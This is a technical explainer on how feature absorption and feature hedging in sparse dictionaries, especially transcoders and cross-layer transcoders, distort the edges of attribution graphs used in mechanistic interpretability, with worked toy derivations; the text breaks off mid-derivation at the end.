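# How feature absorption and feature hedging distort the edges of transcoder attribution graphs

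## How transcoders produce an attribution graph, and two ways a dictionary can go wrong

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output for one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal state that a person may be able to name, such as "this word starts with S", and each edge has a number that measures how much one piece contributed to a later one. These graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained neural networks have learned. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gave the method its current form and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

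The nodes come from a sparse dictionary, a second network trained to re-express the model's activity in units that are mostly off. Two errors are common in such dictionaries. In feature absorption, the unit for a general property stays off in some cases where the property is present, and a more specific unit activates instead. In feature hedging, one unit mixes properties that tend to occur together. Since most edges in an attribution graph start or end at a dictionary unit, either error can give an edge the wrong weight or attach it to the wrong node. However, most of what researchers know about these errors comes from a different kind of dictionary than the one the graphs use.

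### Why researchers replace the MLP layers

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, adds an output computed from that token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

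Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for tracing a computation, even though the model already comes divided into them. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features must then overlap.

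One response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild a model's activation vector from a small number of active units. Researchers often call these units features, but it is safer to reserve "feature" for a property that the language model itself represents or computes, and to call one unit of a trained dictionary a "latent". Shi and colleagues make this distinction because training is supposed to make latents match features, but we can't assume in advance that it will.

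SAEs describe a model's states well enough, but it is hard to use them to trace the steps between states. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE latent tends to be a dense combination of many neurons. Tracing one latent's effect on another through an MLP may therefore mean accounting for an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Using gradients avoids this work, but the result holds only for the input tested. If an experiment on one prompt shows that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent, we still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would still do so in another sentence.

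The solution that Dunefsky and colleagues explored is the transcoder. Like an SAE it has an encoder, a sparse middle layer and a decoder. Unlike an SAE it takes in what enters the MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can take the MLP's place in the computation. For an MLP input $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

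ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent $i$ has two vectors: a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder vector, which determines what the latent reads, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, which is what it writes. The activation $a_i$ scales the writing. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1 .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, a sum of activations that discourages many latents from being active at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. With $\mathbf{x}$ instead of $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ as the target, the same equations describe an SAE.

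Two numbers characterise a trained dictionary: its width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active at one token. The width is often at least 32 times the size of the input vector (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). The person who trains the dictionary chooses the width and L0, either directly or through $\lambda$.

### Transcoders that write to many layers

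The simplest way to cover a whole model is to train one transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output,

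$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and outputs zero otherwise. The reconstruction loss sums the squared error over layers. The penalty is $\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i)$, where $c$ is a constant and the norm is taken over all of the latent's decoder weights. Since tanh levels off at 1, each strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the loss regardless of its exact activation, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

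CLTs are attractive because they produce shorter graphs. Many models amplify the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, where the CLT graph had only latents in layer 1. They also point out that Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another along the per-layer path, and that the CLT graph hides this interaction even if the model really computes that way.

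Their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. More recent CLTs are no more accurate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using 32,768 latents per layer. They dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the 360 highest-scoring latents at each token, counted across all layers. This CLT left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A comparison CLT with JumpReLU and a sparsity penalty left 32% unexplained with 452 active latents.

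### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a "replacement model", but it is not a faithful enough copy to study in place of the original. With the best CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still quotes the figure of about 50%. Small errors in early layers grow as they distort the inputs to later layers.

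Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to the Qwen-3 family, describes the steps. Researchers first run the original model on the prompt. They then replace each MLP with its transcoder and, at every layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Finally, they freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each token attends to each earlier one) and the denominators used to normalise the model's vectors at their values from the original run.

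The error terms make the local model agree exactly with the original on this prompt. Freezing makes the local model almost entirely linear, since attention with a fixed pattern is a weighted sum of linear maps. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each latent. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Agreement on the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the local model reaches its output by the same mechanism as the original.

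### Nodes, edges and what the graph leaves out

An attribution graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the latents (one node for each latent at each token where it is active), the error terms, and the logits of the most likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

An edge is the direct effect of its source on its target. With one transcoder per layer, the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

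$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J\, \mathbf{e}_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s$ its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_t$ the target's encoder vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for Gemma 3, a model from Google that handles images as well as text. The matrix $J$ is the frozen Jacobian. It adds up every linear route from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their patterns held fixed. When source and target sit at the same token and no head intervenes, $J$ amounts to the identity, apart from the frozen normalisation, and the edge reduces to the product that Dunefsky and colleagues derived: activation times the dot product of decoder and encoder. A CLT latent writes at several layers, so its edge is a sum over them:

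$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t} .$$

Because everything between latents is linear, the edges into a target add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any constant bias: $h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$. On a given prompt, the original model determines the target's input vector, and the target's encoder determines $h_t$ from that vector. An error in the upstream latents can therefore change how the total is divided among the sources, including error nodes, but not the total itself.

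The full graph is too big to look at, with up to millions of edges for even a short prompt, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes, and the entries that lead to the logits, weighted by each logit's probability, give each node's influence on the output. The default is to keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes tenfold and the edges about five-hundredfold. For one prompt about an acronym, the 80% setting left 55 nodes and a 95% setting left 236. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say themselves, and an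 edge may be absent from a published graph merely because it fell below one.

Inactive latents are also absent from the graph, because every outgoing edge of a latent $s$ is zero when $a_s = 0$, and the algorithm traces inputs only for active latents. This keeps the graph manageable, since the dictionary has tens of millions of latents and only a few hundred are active at any token. But it also hides some mechanisms. In Haiku, latents for known people and places suppress latents for "can't answer", so the suppressed latents do not appear in the graph for a question about a famous person. A researcher who already suspects their role can add them by hand. The graph also omits any latent that should be active but is off because of a fault in the dictionary.

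### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named feature absorption in SAEs. It can occur when one feature is present only if another is. For example, "is the word *short*" is a child of the parent feature "starts with S". A clean dictionary would have one latent for each feature, and both would be active on the word "short". In an absorbing dictionary, the "starts with S" latent is active on most S-words but not on "short", and the "short" latent writes the directions of both features.

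The sparsity penalty pushes training toward absorption. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for parent and child, each present with strength 1, and hold all decoder vectors to length one. On "short", the clean dictionary needs two latents with activation 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The absorbing dictionary needs one latent that writes along $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ with activation $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.4\lambda$. Both reconstruct the input perfectly. The parent's latent stays off on "short" if its encoder reads $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$, which gives 1 on an ordinary S-word and 0 on "short". If the penalty counts active latents, or their number is fixed, absorption still uses one latent instead of two. Absorption depends on the hierarchy, because if "short" could occur without "starts with S", a latent that always wrote both would sometimes write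 a property that was not there.

### Hedging, and how it differs from splitting

Hedging needs less. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, consider an SAE with too few latents, so that two correlated features $f_1$ and $f_2$ have one latent between them. The best outcome for a human reader would be a latent that tracks $f_1$ and ignores $f_2$. Squared error favours a blend. Suppose the latent has activation 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present, and the decoder also has a constant bias. The amount of $f_2$ in the latent's decoder vector that minimises the error is then

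$$\beta = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1).$$

It is zero if the features are independent, positive if they tend to occur together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The toy SAEs in *Feature Hedging* showed all three patterns. The formula simplifies by holding the encoder fixed, whereas in the trained SAEs the encoder took on roughly the same mixture as the decoder.

Feature splitting resembles both errors but is often harmless. In splitting, several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace a single latent from a narrower one. For instance, *A is for Absorption* reports that one SAE has separate latents for tokens that start with uppercase "L" and with lowercase "l". Together they still cover the letter, and whether the split latents or the single one is more useful depends on the question. In absorption, the general latent remains and appears to cover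 every case, but it fails to fire on some tokens that fit its label.

*Feature Hedging* compares absorption and hedging directly, and the table follows its account.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared reconstruction error |
| Effect of width | Worse in wider dictionaries | Worse in narrower dictionaries |
| Condition on the features | A hierarchy: the child occurs only with the parent | Any correlation, positive or negative |
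| Latents available | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different: the parent's encoder excludes the child, and the child's decoder gains the parent's direction | Alike: both take on some of the other feature |

A dictionary will usually have both absorption and hedging. Even very wide dictionaries seem to lack latents for some of a model's features, which allows hedging, and they also have latents for many parent-child pairs, which allows absorption. Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption increases hedging.

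All of this work concerned SAEs, and neither paper measured an edge. Transcoders probably have the same errors, because the two parts of the loss that cause them are the same. The geometry carries over less directly, because a transcoder's encoder vectors describe what enters an MLP and its decoder vectors describe what leaves it, so "the direction of a feature" means something different for each. Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of their CLTs, with the example of a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

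### Three ways for an edge to be wrong

We can define edge errors by comparing the dictionary's graph with a hypothetical reference graph for the same prompt, whose nodes are the model's own features and whose edges are the true direct effects between them. A reference edge is missing if the dictionary's graph has no edge between the corresponding latents. It is duplicated if it appears as several edges in the dictionary's graph, each with part of the weight. It is misattributed if its weight appears on an edge whose source or target represents a different feature.

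One fault can produce more than one kind of edge error. Suppose a later latent reads "starts with S". On the word "short", absorption removes the edge from the parent's latent and puts its weight on an edge from the "short" latent, so the graph has both a missing edge and a misattributed one. With hedging, the graph can likewise attribute $f_2$'s effect to the latent for $f_1$.

Duplication requires latents that are active together. The two "L" latents above cause no duplication on any single prompt, because a token cannot start with both an uppercase and a lowercase letter. But Ameisen and colleagues found three latents active on the word "Digital" in their acronym prompt, each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers routinely merge such latents by hand into a supernode, a group treated as one node.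 Merging repairs a duplicated edge if the researcher picks the right latents, but it cannot restore a latent that was off and so never appeared in the graph.

The reference graph is almost never available for a trained language model. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, and the width of a dictionary is not a count of them. They cite the release notes of Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs, which warn that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. An attribution graph can also pass its internal checks while assigning credit incorrectly. If an absorbing dictionary reconstructs the MLP's output perfectly, as it can, its error nodes are empty, the local replacement model matches the original, and every target's incoming edges add up as they should. To catch the error, a researcher needs outside knowledge of at least one feature,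 either from a toy model built with known features or from an easily checked property such as a word's first letter.

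## Theory: what absorption does to edges

We don't know the true features behind a real attribution graph, so we use a small example in which we choose them ourselves. An edge is the product of an activation, a decoder vector and an encoder vector. Absorption changes all three, so we can calculate how it changes the graph. It helps to know first how strongly training favors absorption, and whether it does so less for transcoders than for SAEs.

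### Why sparsity favours absorption

In the earlier example of "short", with unit-length decoders and perpendicular features, absorption lowered the L1 penalty (the sum of activations) from 2 to $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues turned the comparison into a proof for SAEs. Their proof covers a whole family of dictionaries, described by a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. With $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ as the directions of parent and child, the two latents are

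$$\mathbf e_P=\mathbf p-\delta\mathbf c,\quad \mathbf d_P=\mathbf p,\qquad\quad \mathbf e_C=\mathbf c,\quad \mathbf d_C=\mathbf c+\delta\mathbf p ,$$

where $\mathbf e$ is an encoder vector and $\mathbf d$ a decoder vector.

When the parent occurs alone, the input is $\mathbf p$. The parent's latent then has activation 1, the child's latent is off, and the output is $\mathbf p$. When both occur, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

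$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf p+(\mathbf c+\delta\mathbf p)=\mathbf p+\mathbf c .$$

The child never occurs alone, because of the hierarchy. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the penalty can favour one dictionary over another. If both features occur with probability $q_{\text{both}}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $q_{\text{alone}}$, the average penalty is

$$q_{\text{both}}(2-\delta)+q_{\text{alone}},$$

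which is lowest at $\delta=1$.

The proof doesn't account for the length of the child's decoder, which grows to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This matters because lengthening decoders and shrinking activations can lower any L1 penalty, so training has to fix the lengths or penalise them. With unit lengths, the penalty on a child token is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.62 at $\delta=\tfrac12$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty, but by less. The features don't have to be perpendicular either, because the absorbing latent's penalty is $\|\mathbf p+\mathbf c\|$, which is less than 2 unless the two directions are identical.

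The same algebra works for a transcoder if the encoders read the directions that represent parent and child in the MLP's input, and the decoders write the directions that the MLP produces for them. The input and output directions can differ, but the proof assumes that the MLP's output for both features together is the sum of its outputs for each alone.

Training doesn't necessarily reach a solution just because its loss is lower, and Chanin and colleagues compare dictionaries only within their family. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025), which covers transcoders as well as SAEs, shows that hierarchical features give rise to absorption patterns that are partial minima of the loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, so training can stall there. The theory covers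 the dictionary but not the edges of a graph.

### The penalty that cross-layer transcoders use

CLTs usually have a tanh penalty instead of L1, and absorption reduces this penalty by a larger fraction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which describes a training setup for SAEs and their multi-layer variants, gives the penalty on one latent as $\lambda\tanh(4\,a\,\|\mathbf d\|)$, where $a$ is the activation. If a CLT uses the same constant of 4, the penalty on "short", in units of $\lambda$, is $2\tanh(4)\approx 1.999$ for the clean dictionary and $\tanh(4\sqrt2)\approx 1.000$ for the absorbing one. Absorption halves the penalty, compared with a 29% reduction under L1, because tanh is already close to its maximum at these strengths. For features a tenth as strong, absorption lowers the penalty from 0.76 to 0.51, or by about a third.

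Partial absorption reduces the tanh penalty much less than full absorption does. At $\delta=\tfrac12$ the penalty is still 1.96, because the parent's latent remains active and incurs nearly its full penalty. At $\delta=0$ the penalty falls at a rate of only about 0.005 per unit of $\delta$, compared with 1 under L1. The tanh penalty would therefore barely push a CLT that had already learned clean latents toward absorption, even though full absorption would halve the penalty. Whether the CLT ends up with clean or absorbing latents may depend on what they learn early in training, when the penalty is weak because Anthropic raises $\lambda$ from zero over the whole of training.

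A CLT's decoders add another incentive for absorption, because the penalty depends on their combined norm. Suppose both features have unit-length vectors at $m$ layers. Adding the parent's direction to the child's latent at each layer raises the norm from $\sqrt m$ to $\sqrt{2m}$, and tanh is flat over that range. The child's latent can therefore produce the parent's output at all $m$ layers, in place of the parent's latent, for almost no extra penalty.

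### When the parent's latent should be the source

The worked examples from here on are this reference's own derivations and use invented features. None of the papers cited in this section measured these edges.

Suppose a later latent $T$ detects "starts with S", so its encoder vector is $\mathbf p$. The source and target are at the same token, so the Jacobian drops out. For simplicity, let the absorbing latent write $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$ with activation 1. Rescaling its decoder to unit length would raise the activation to $\sqrt2$ and leave its outgoing edges unchanged.

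| Edge on the word "short" | Clean dictionary | Full absorption | Partial absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent to $T$ | $1$ | none (latent off) | $1-\delta$ |
| "Short" latent to $T$ | $\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf p=0$ | $(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)\cdot\mathbf p=1$ | $\delta$ |
| Total input to $T$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |

The total input to $T$ stays the same, and this holds far beyond the example. Adding up the edges from all the latents of one transcoder to any target $t$ gives

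$$\sum_s A_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_s a_s\mathbf d_s\Big)^{\!\top} J\,\mathbf e_t=\hat{\mathbf y}^{\top}J\,\mathbf e_t ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf y}$ is the transcoder's output, leaving out its constant bias. The individual latents have dropped out of the right-hand side. Any two transcoders with the same output on a token therefore send the same total to every later target, however differently they divide it.

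This is why an absorbing dictionary can pass the internal checks described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues also score graphs by how much influence passes through latents instead of error nodes, and both dictionaries in the table would get a perfect score. More generally, Tang and colleagues point out that a dictionary with more latents than the model has features can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of those features.

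Ablating the "short" latent would correctly show that its vector matters, but not that "short" is the wrong label for it. Suppose a researcher subtracts what the latent writes from the real model's MLP output. This removes $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$, and $T$ loses an input of 1, as the graph predicted. Ameisen and colleagues warn that steering experiments are almost bound to confirm direct edges, because the experiment and the edge both measure the effect of the same decoder on the same encoder. They regard the effects beyond the target as the real test. But in this example those effects also match the prediction, because the real model has lost its "starts with S" signal.

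Ablating the parent's latent can lead to the opposite mistake. The latent is already off on this word, so ablating it changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't use "starts with S" there.

A finer ablation does separate the two features. Removing only the $\mathbf p$ part of what the "short" latent writes takes $T$'s input to 0, and removing only the $\mathbf c$ part leaves it at 1. Chanin and colleagues ran a version of this check on a "short" latent in an SAE for Gemma, which required an independent estimate of $\mathbf p$.

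### Cancelled edges and scattered rules

The example becomes harder to diagnose if the later transcoder absorbs the same pair of features. Its own "starts with S" latent then reads $\mathbf p-\mathbf c$, and the edge to it from the earlier "short" latent is

$$(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)\cdot(\mathbf p-\mathbf c)=0 .$$

The later "short" latent reads $\mathbf c$ and receives an edge of weight 1. A graph for this word would show a chain of "short" latents from layer to layer, with no edge between "short" and "starts with S" that might prompt a researcher to look closer.

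The same calculation shows how absorption can hide inhibition. Suppose the model itself has a later feature that "starts with S" excites and "short" suppresses. A clean dictionary gives two edges, $+1$ and $-1$, while an absorbing one gives a single edge of 0. If other sources keep the later feature active, its total input is still right, but the graph contains neither effect.

Across many prompts, absorption splits a single rule into many edges. The graph for "short" has an edge from "short" to $T$, the graph for another absorbed word has an edge from that word's latent, and only the graphs for ordinary S-words have the general edge. Averaging doesn't restore the rule. One summary that Ameisen and colleagues use multiplies the fixed weight between two latents by the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active. Suppose 20 absorbed words each make up 2% of S-word tokens,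 and $T$ is active on all S-words. In a clean dictionary, the "starts with S" latent has an average edge of 1. With absorption, its average edge is 0.6, and each of the 20 word latents has an average edge of 0.02. Together the word latents account for 40% of the rule, but a researcher who ranks sources by average effect might never reach them.

### When the parent's latent should be the target

Absorption also changes the edges that lead into the two latents. Python code illustrates this better than the word "short", where a single token embedding can supply the evidence for both features. A return statement is valid only inside a function, so "in a return statement" is a child of "in a function". The keyword "def", which opens the function, causes the parent feature, and the keyword "return" causes the child.

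Suppose an MLP in the model has two independent mechanisms. One reads a signal from "def" and writes "in a function". The other reads a signal from "return" and writes "in a return statement". A later latent $T$, which promotes the names of the function's arguments, reads only "in a function". All strengths are 1. The true path to $T$ starts at "def", and "return" has no effect on $T$.

When an absorbing transcoder replaces the MLP, its latent $F$, which a researcher would label "in a function", reads the "def" signal minus the "return" signal. Its latent $R$, "in a return statement", reads the "return" signal alone and writes both output directions. On a token inside a return statement, $F$ receives $1-1=0$ and stays off, so the graph loses that node and its two incoming edges, $+1$ from "def" and $-1$ from "return". The remaining path runs from "return" through $R$ to $T$ with strength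 1. The graph therefore attributes $T$ to "return", which is irrelevant, and omits the effect of "def", the true cause.

We can use the dictionary in two ways to predict what would happen if we removed one of the causes. We can keep the set of active latents fixed and follow the edges of the frozen graph, or we can re-run the replacement model, so that each encoder reads its changed input and latents may switch on or off. The choice matters in practice. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that, in five pairs of public SAEs, zeroing one latent changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For the Python example, the input to $T$ would be as follows.

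| Cause removed | Real model | Frozen graph | Replacement model, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "def" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "return" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frozen graph mispredicts the effect of each cause on its own. Re-running the replacement model fixes the prediction for "return", because $F$ switches on once nothing suppresses it, but not the prediction for "def". There, $F$ receives $0-1=-1$ and stays off, while $R$ keeps writing "in a function" even though the evidence for a function is gone.

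A formula explains the difference. Let $x$ be the strength of the "def" signal and $y$ the strength of the "return" signal. The real model sends $x$ to $T$. The absorbing transcoder sends

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+y=\max(x,y).$$

The two agree whenever $x\ge y$, which includes every case the hierarchy allows at these strengths: neither signal, "def" alone, or both. They disagree when "return" occurs without "def". Valid code never contains that combination, so training never penalises the error, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't help. An intervention can still create the combination.

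An experiment on the real model would contradict the graph. If the researcher removes the "return" signal before it reaches the MLP and lets the MLP respond, $T$ stays at 1 instead of falling to 0 as the graph predicted. Ameisen and colleagues consider such knock-on effects informative, but they also note that initially inactive components may correct for a perturbation and dampen its effect. A researcher who saw $T$ hold steady while $F$ switched on could therefore mistake $F$ for a backup mechanism inside the model. The model's own "in a function" signal was there all along, and only the dictionary's description of it changed.

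### Partial absorption and pruning

Under partial absorption, the frozen graph correctly predicts the effect of removing either cause as long as $F$ remains active. The two paths from "return" to $T$ cancel, because one runs through $F$ with weight $-\delta$ and the other through $R$ with weight $+\delta$. The path from "def" through $F$ keeps its full weight of 1. The re-run replacement model now does worse than the frozen graph when "def" is removed, since it computes $\max(x,\delta y)$ and leaves an input of $\delta$ where the real model has 0. Once $F$ switches off completely, the cancelling path disappears and the frozen graph's predictions fail abruptly.

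But researchers rarely read a graph by adding up signed paths. The influence score described earlier takes absolute values, so positive and negative paths can't cancel. If $\delta=0.95$, the edge from $F$ to $T$ is 0.05 and the edge from $R$ to $T$ is 0.95. About half of $F$'s rescaled input comes from "def", so "def" gets a little under 3% of the influence on $T$ and "return" gets over 97%. At the default setting, pruning would probably delete $F$. The published graph would then look the same as one with full absorption, although the unpruned graph still contained the right answer. A JumpReLU threshold above 0.05 would have the same effect, because it would turn $F$ off before the graph was built.

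### Could the specific latent be the model's own lookup?

All of this assumes that we know what the MLP computes. If we don't, the graph may be correct. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so an SAE latent that reads "short" and also writes "starts with S" is suspicious. But a transcoder predicts an MLP's output, and MLPs transform their inputs. The model has to store the fact that "short" begins with S somewhere. If an early MLP stores such facts word by word, then a transcoder latent that reads "short" and writes "starts with S" describes the mechanism correctly. The edge from that latent to $T$ is then also correct, and the supposedly clean dictionary misrepresents the model.

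Lookups of this kind do seem to occur. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found latents that read a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9, and promote numbers ending in 5. They also explain why the CLT needs these latents. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the other two is positive too. A single latent that reads the two numbers therefore can't detect that the sum is 5 without also responding to a pair whose sum is 4 or 6, so the CLT needs latents for particular pairs first.

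We can't tell which account is right from ordinary prompts, because a word-by-word lookup and a general mechanism give the same output on all of them. Ablating the "short" latent doesn't help either, as it has the same effect on $T$ in both cases. The accounts differ in what the parent's output depends on, so we would need to remove the parent's evidence from the MLP's input and keep the child's, as in the "def" row of the table. If the MLP still writes the parent's direction, it uses a word-by-word lookup, and if it stops, the transcoder has absorbed the parent.

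The MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, offers a related test. In the Python example, let the rows be the outputs "in a function" and "in a return statement", and the columns the signals from "def" and "return". On a token where both signals are present, with a small positive threshold to keep $F$ off,

$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

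The MLP and the transcoder have identical outputs, but the top rows of their matrices are opposites. "In a function" depends on "def" in the MLP and on "return" in the transcoder. If the model used a lookup, the two matrices would match.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) proposed comparing Jacobians in this way for a closely related fault. In its toy experiment, one transcoder latent was dedicated to a single, frequently repeated input, and the ordinary latents rotated to stay off on that input, although the network being imitated did not treat it differently from other inputs. Olah considers such a latent legitimate if the underlying model also memorised the input. The experiment examined the transcoder's latents and Jacobian but did not build an attribution graph.

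Both tests require the directions of the parent's and the child's evidence, which researchers seldom know in a real language model. Olah also expects superposition to blur the MLP's Jacobian, because the neurons that carry one feature also carry parts of others. Even a faithful transcoder therefore shouldn't match the Jacobian exactly. It makes more sense to ask which signal the parent's output mainly depends on, though it may depend on both. If the MLP's top row were $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, half of the edge from the specific latent would be correct and the other half misattributed.

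The lookup defence is most plausible in the earliest layers, where the residual stream may not yet represent "starts with S". In later layers it already does, so an MLP can strengthen that signal without deriving it from "short" again. CLTs are especially hard to judge because their latents write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that CLTs can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. A CLT latent for "short" could therefore describe a genuine lookup in layer 2 and also write "starts with S" in layer 10, where the real model only amplifies what it computed earlier. Since a CLT edge sums the contributions from all these layers, a single edge can be partly a true lookup and partly absorption.

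## Theory: what hedging does to edges

Absorption requires separate latents for the parent and the child, but in a narrower dictionary the child may not have one. Suppose the Python example had a single latent $H$ for "in a function" and "in a return statement". A researcher would label $H$ "in a function", because that is the feature it tracks best. But training will also mix some of "in a return statement" into $H$, and we can calculate how this changes the edges on both sides of it.

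### Why squared error favours a blend

Let $\mathbf f_1$ and $\mathbf f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "in a function" and "in a return statement". *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) calculates the loss of a one-latent SAE for every mixture of two such features. In one case, $\mathbf f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has no bias, and its encoder and decoder are the same unit vector $\mathbf l=\cos\theta\,\mathbf f_1+\sin\theta\,\mathbf f_2$.

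For an input $\mathbf x$, the latent's activation is $\mathbf l\cdot\mathbf x$ and the output is $(\mathbf l\cdot\mathbf x)\,\mathbf l$. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when $\mathbf f_1$ occurs alone and $1-\sin2\theta$ when both features occur, so the expected loss is

$$L(\theta)=0.3\,\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta=0$ the latent is exactly $\mathbf f_1$. The loss is then 0.1, all of it from inputs where the SAE misses $\mathbf f_2$. Now rotate the latent slightly toward $\mathbf f_2$. The cost on inputs with $\mathbf f_1$ alone grows with $\theta^2$, but the saving on inputs with both features grows with $\theta$. For a small enough rotation the saving is larger, however rare $\mathbf f_2$ is. The minimum is at $\tan2\theta=2(0.1)/0.3$, or about 17 degrees, which gives

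$$\mathbf l\approx0.957\,\mathbf f_1+0.290\,\mathbf f_2,\qquad L\approx0.070 .$$

We can get the same answer from linear algebra. Minimising the loss means maximising the average of $(\mathbf l\cdot\mathbf x)^2$, so the best latent is the top eigenvector of

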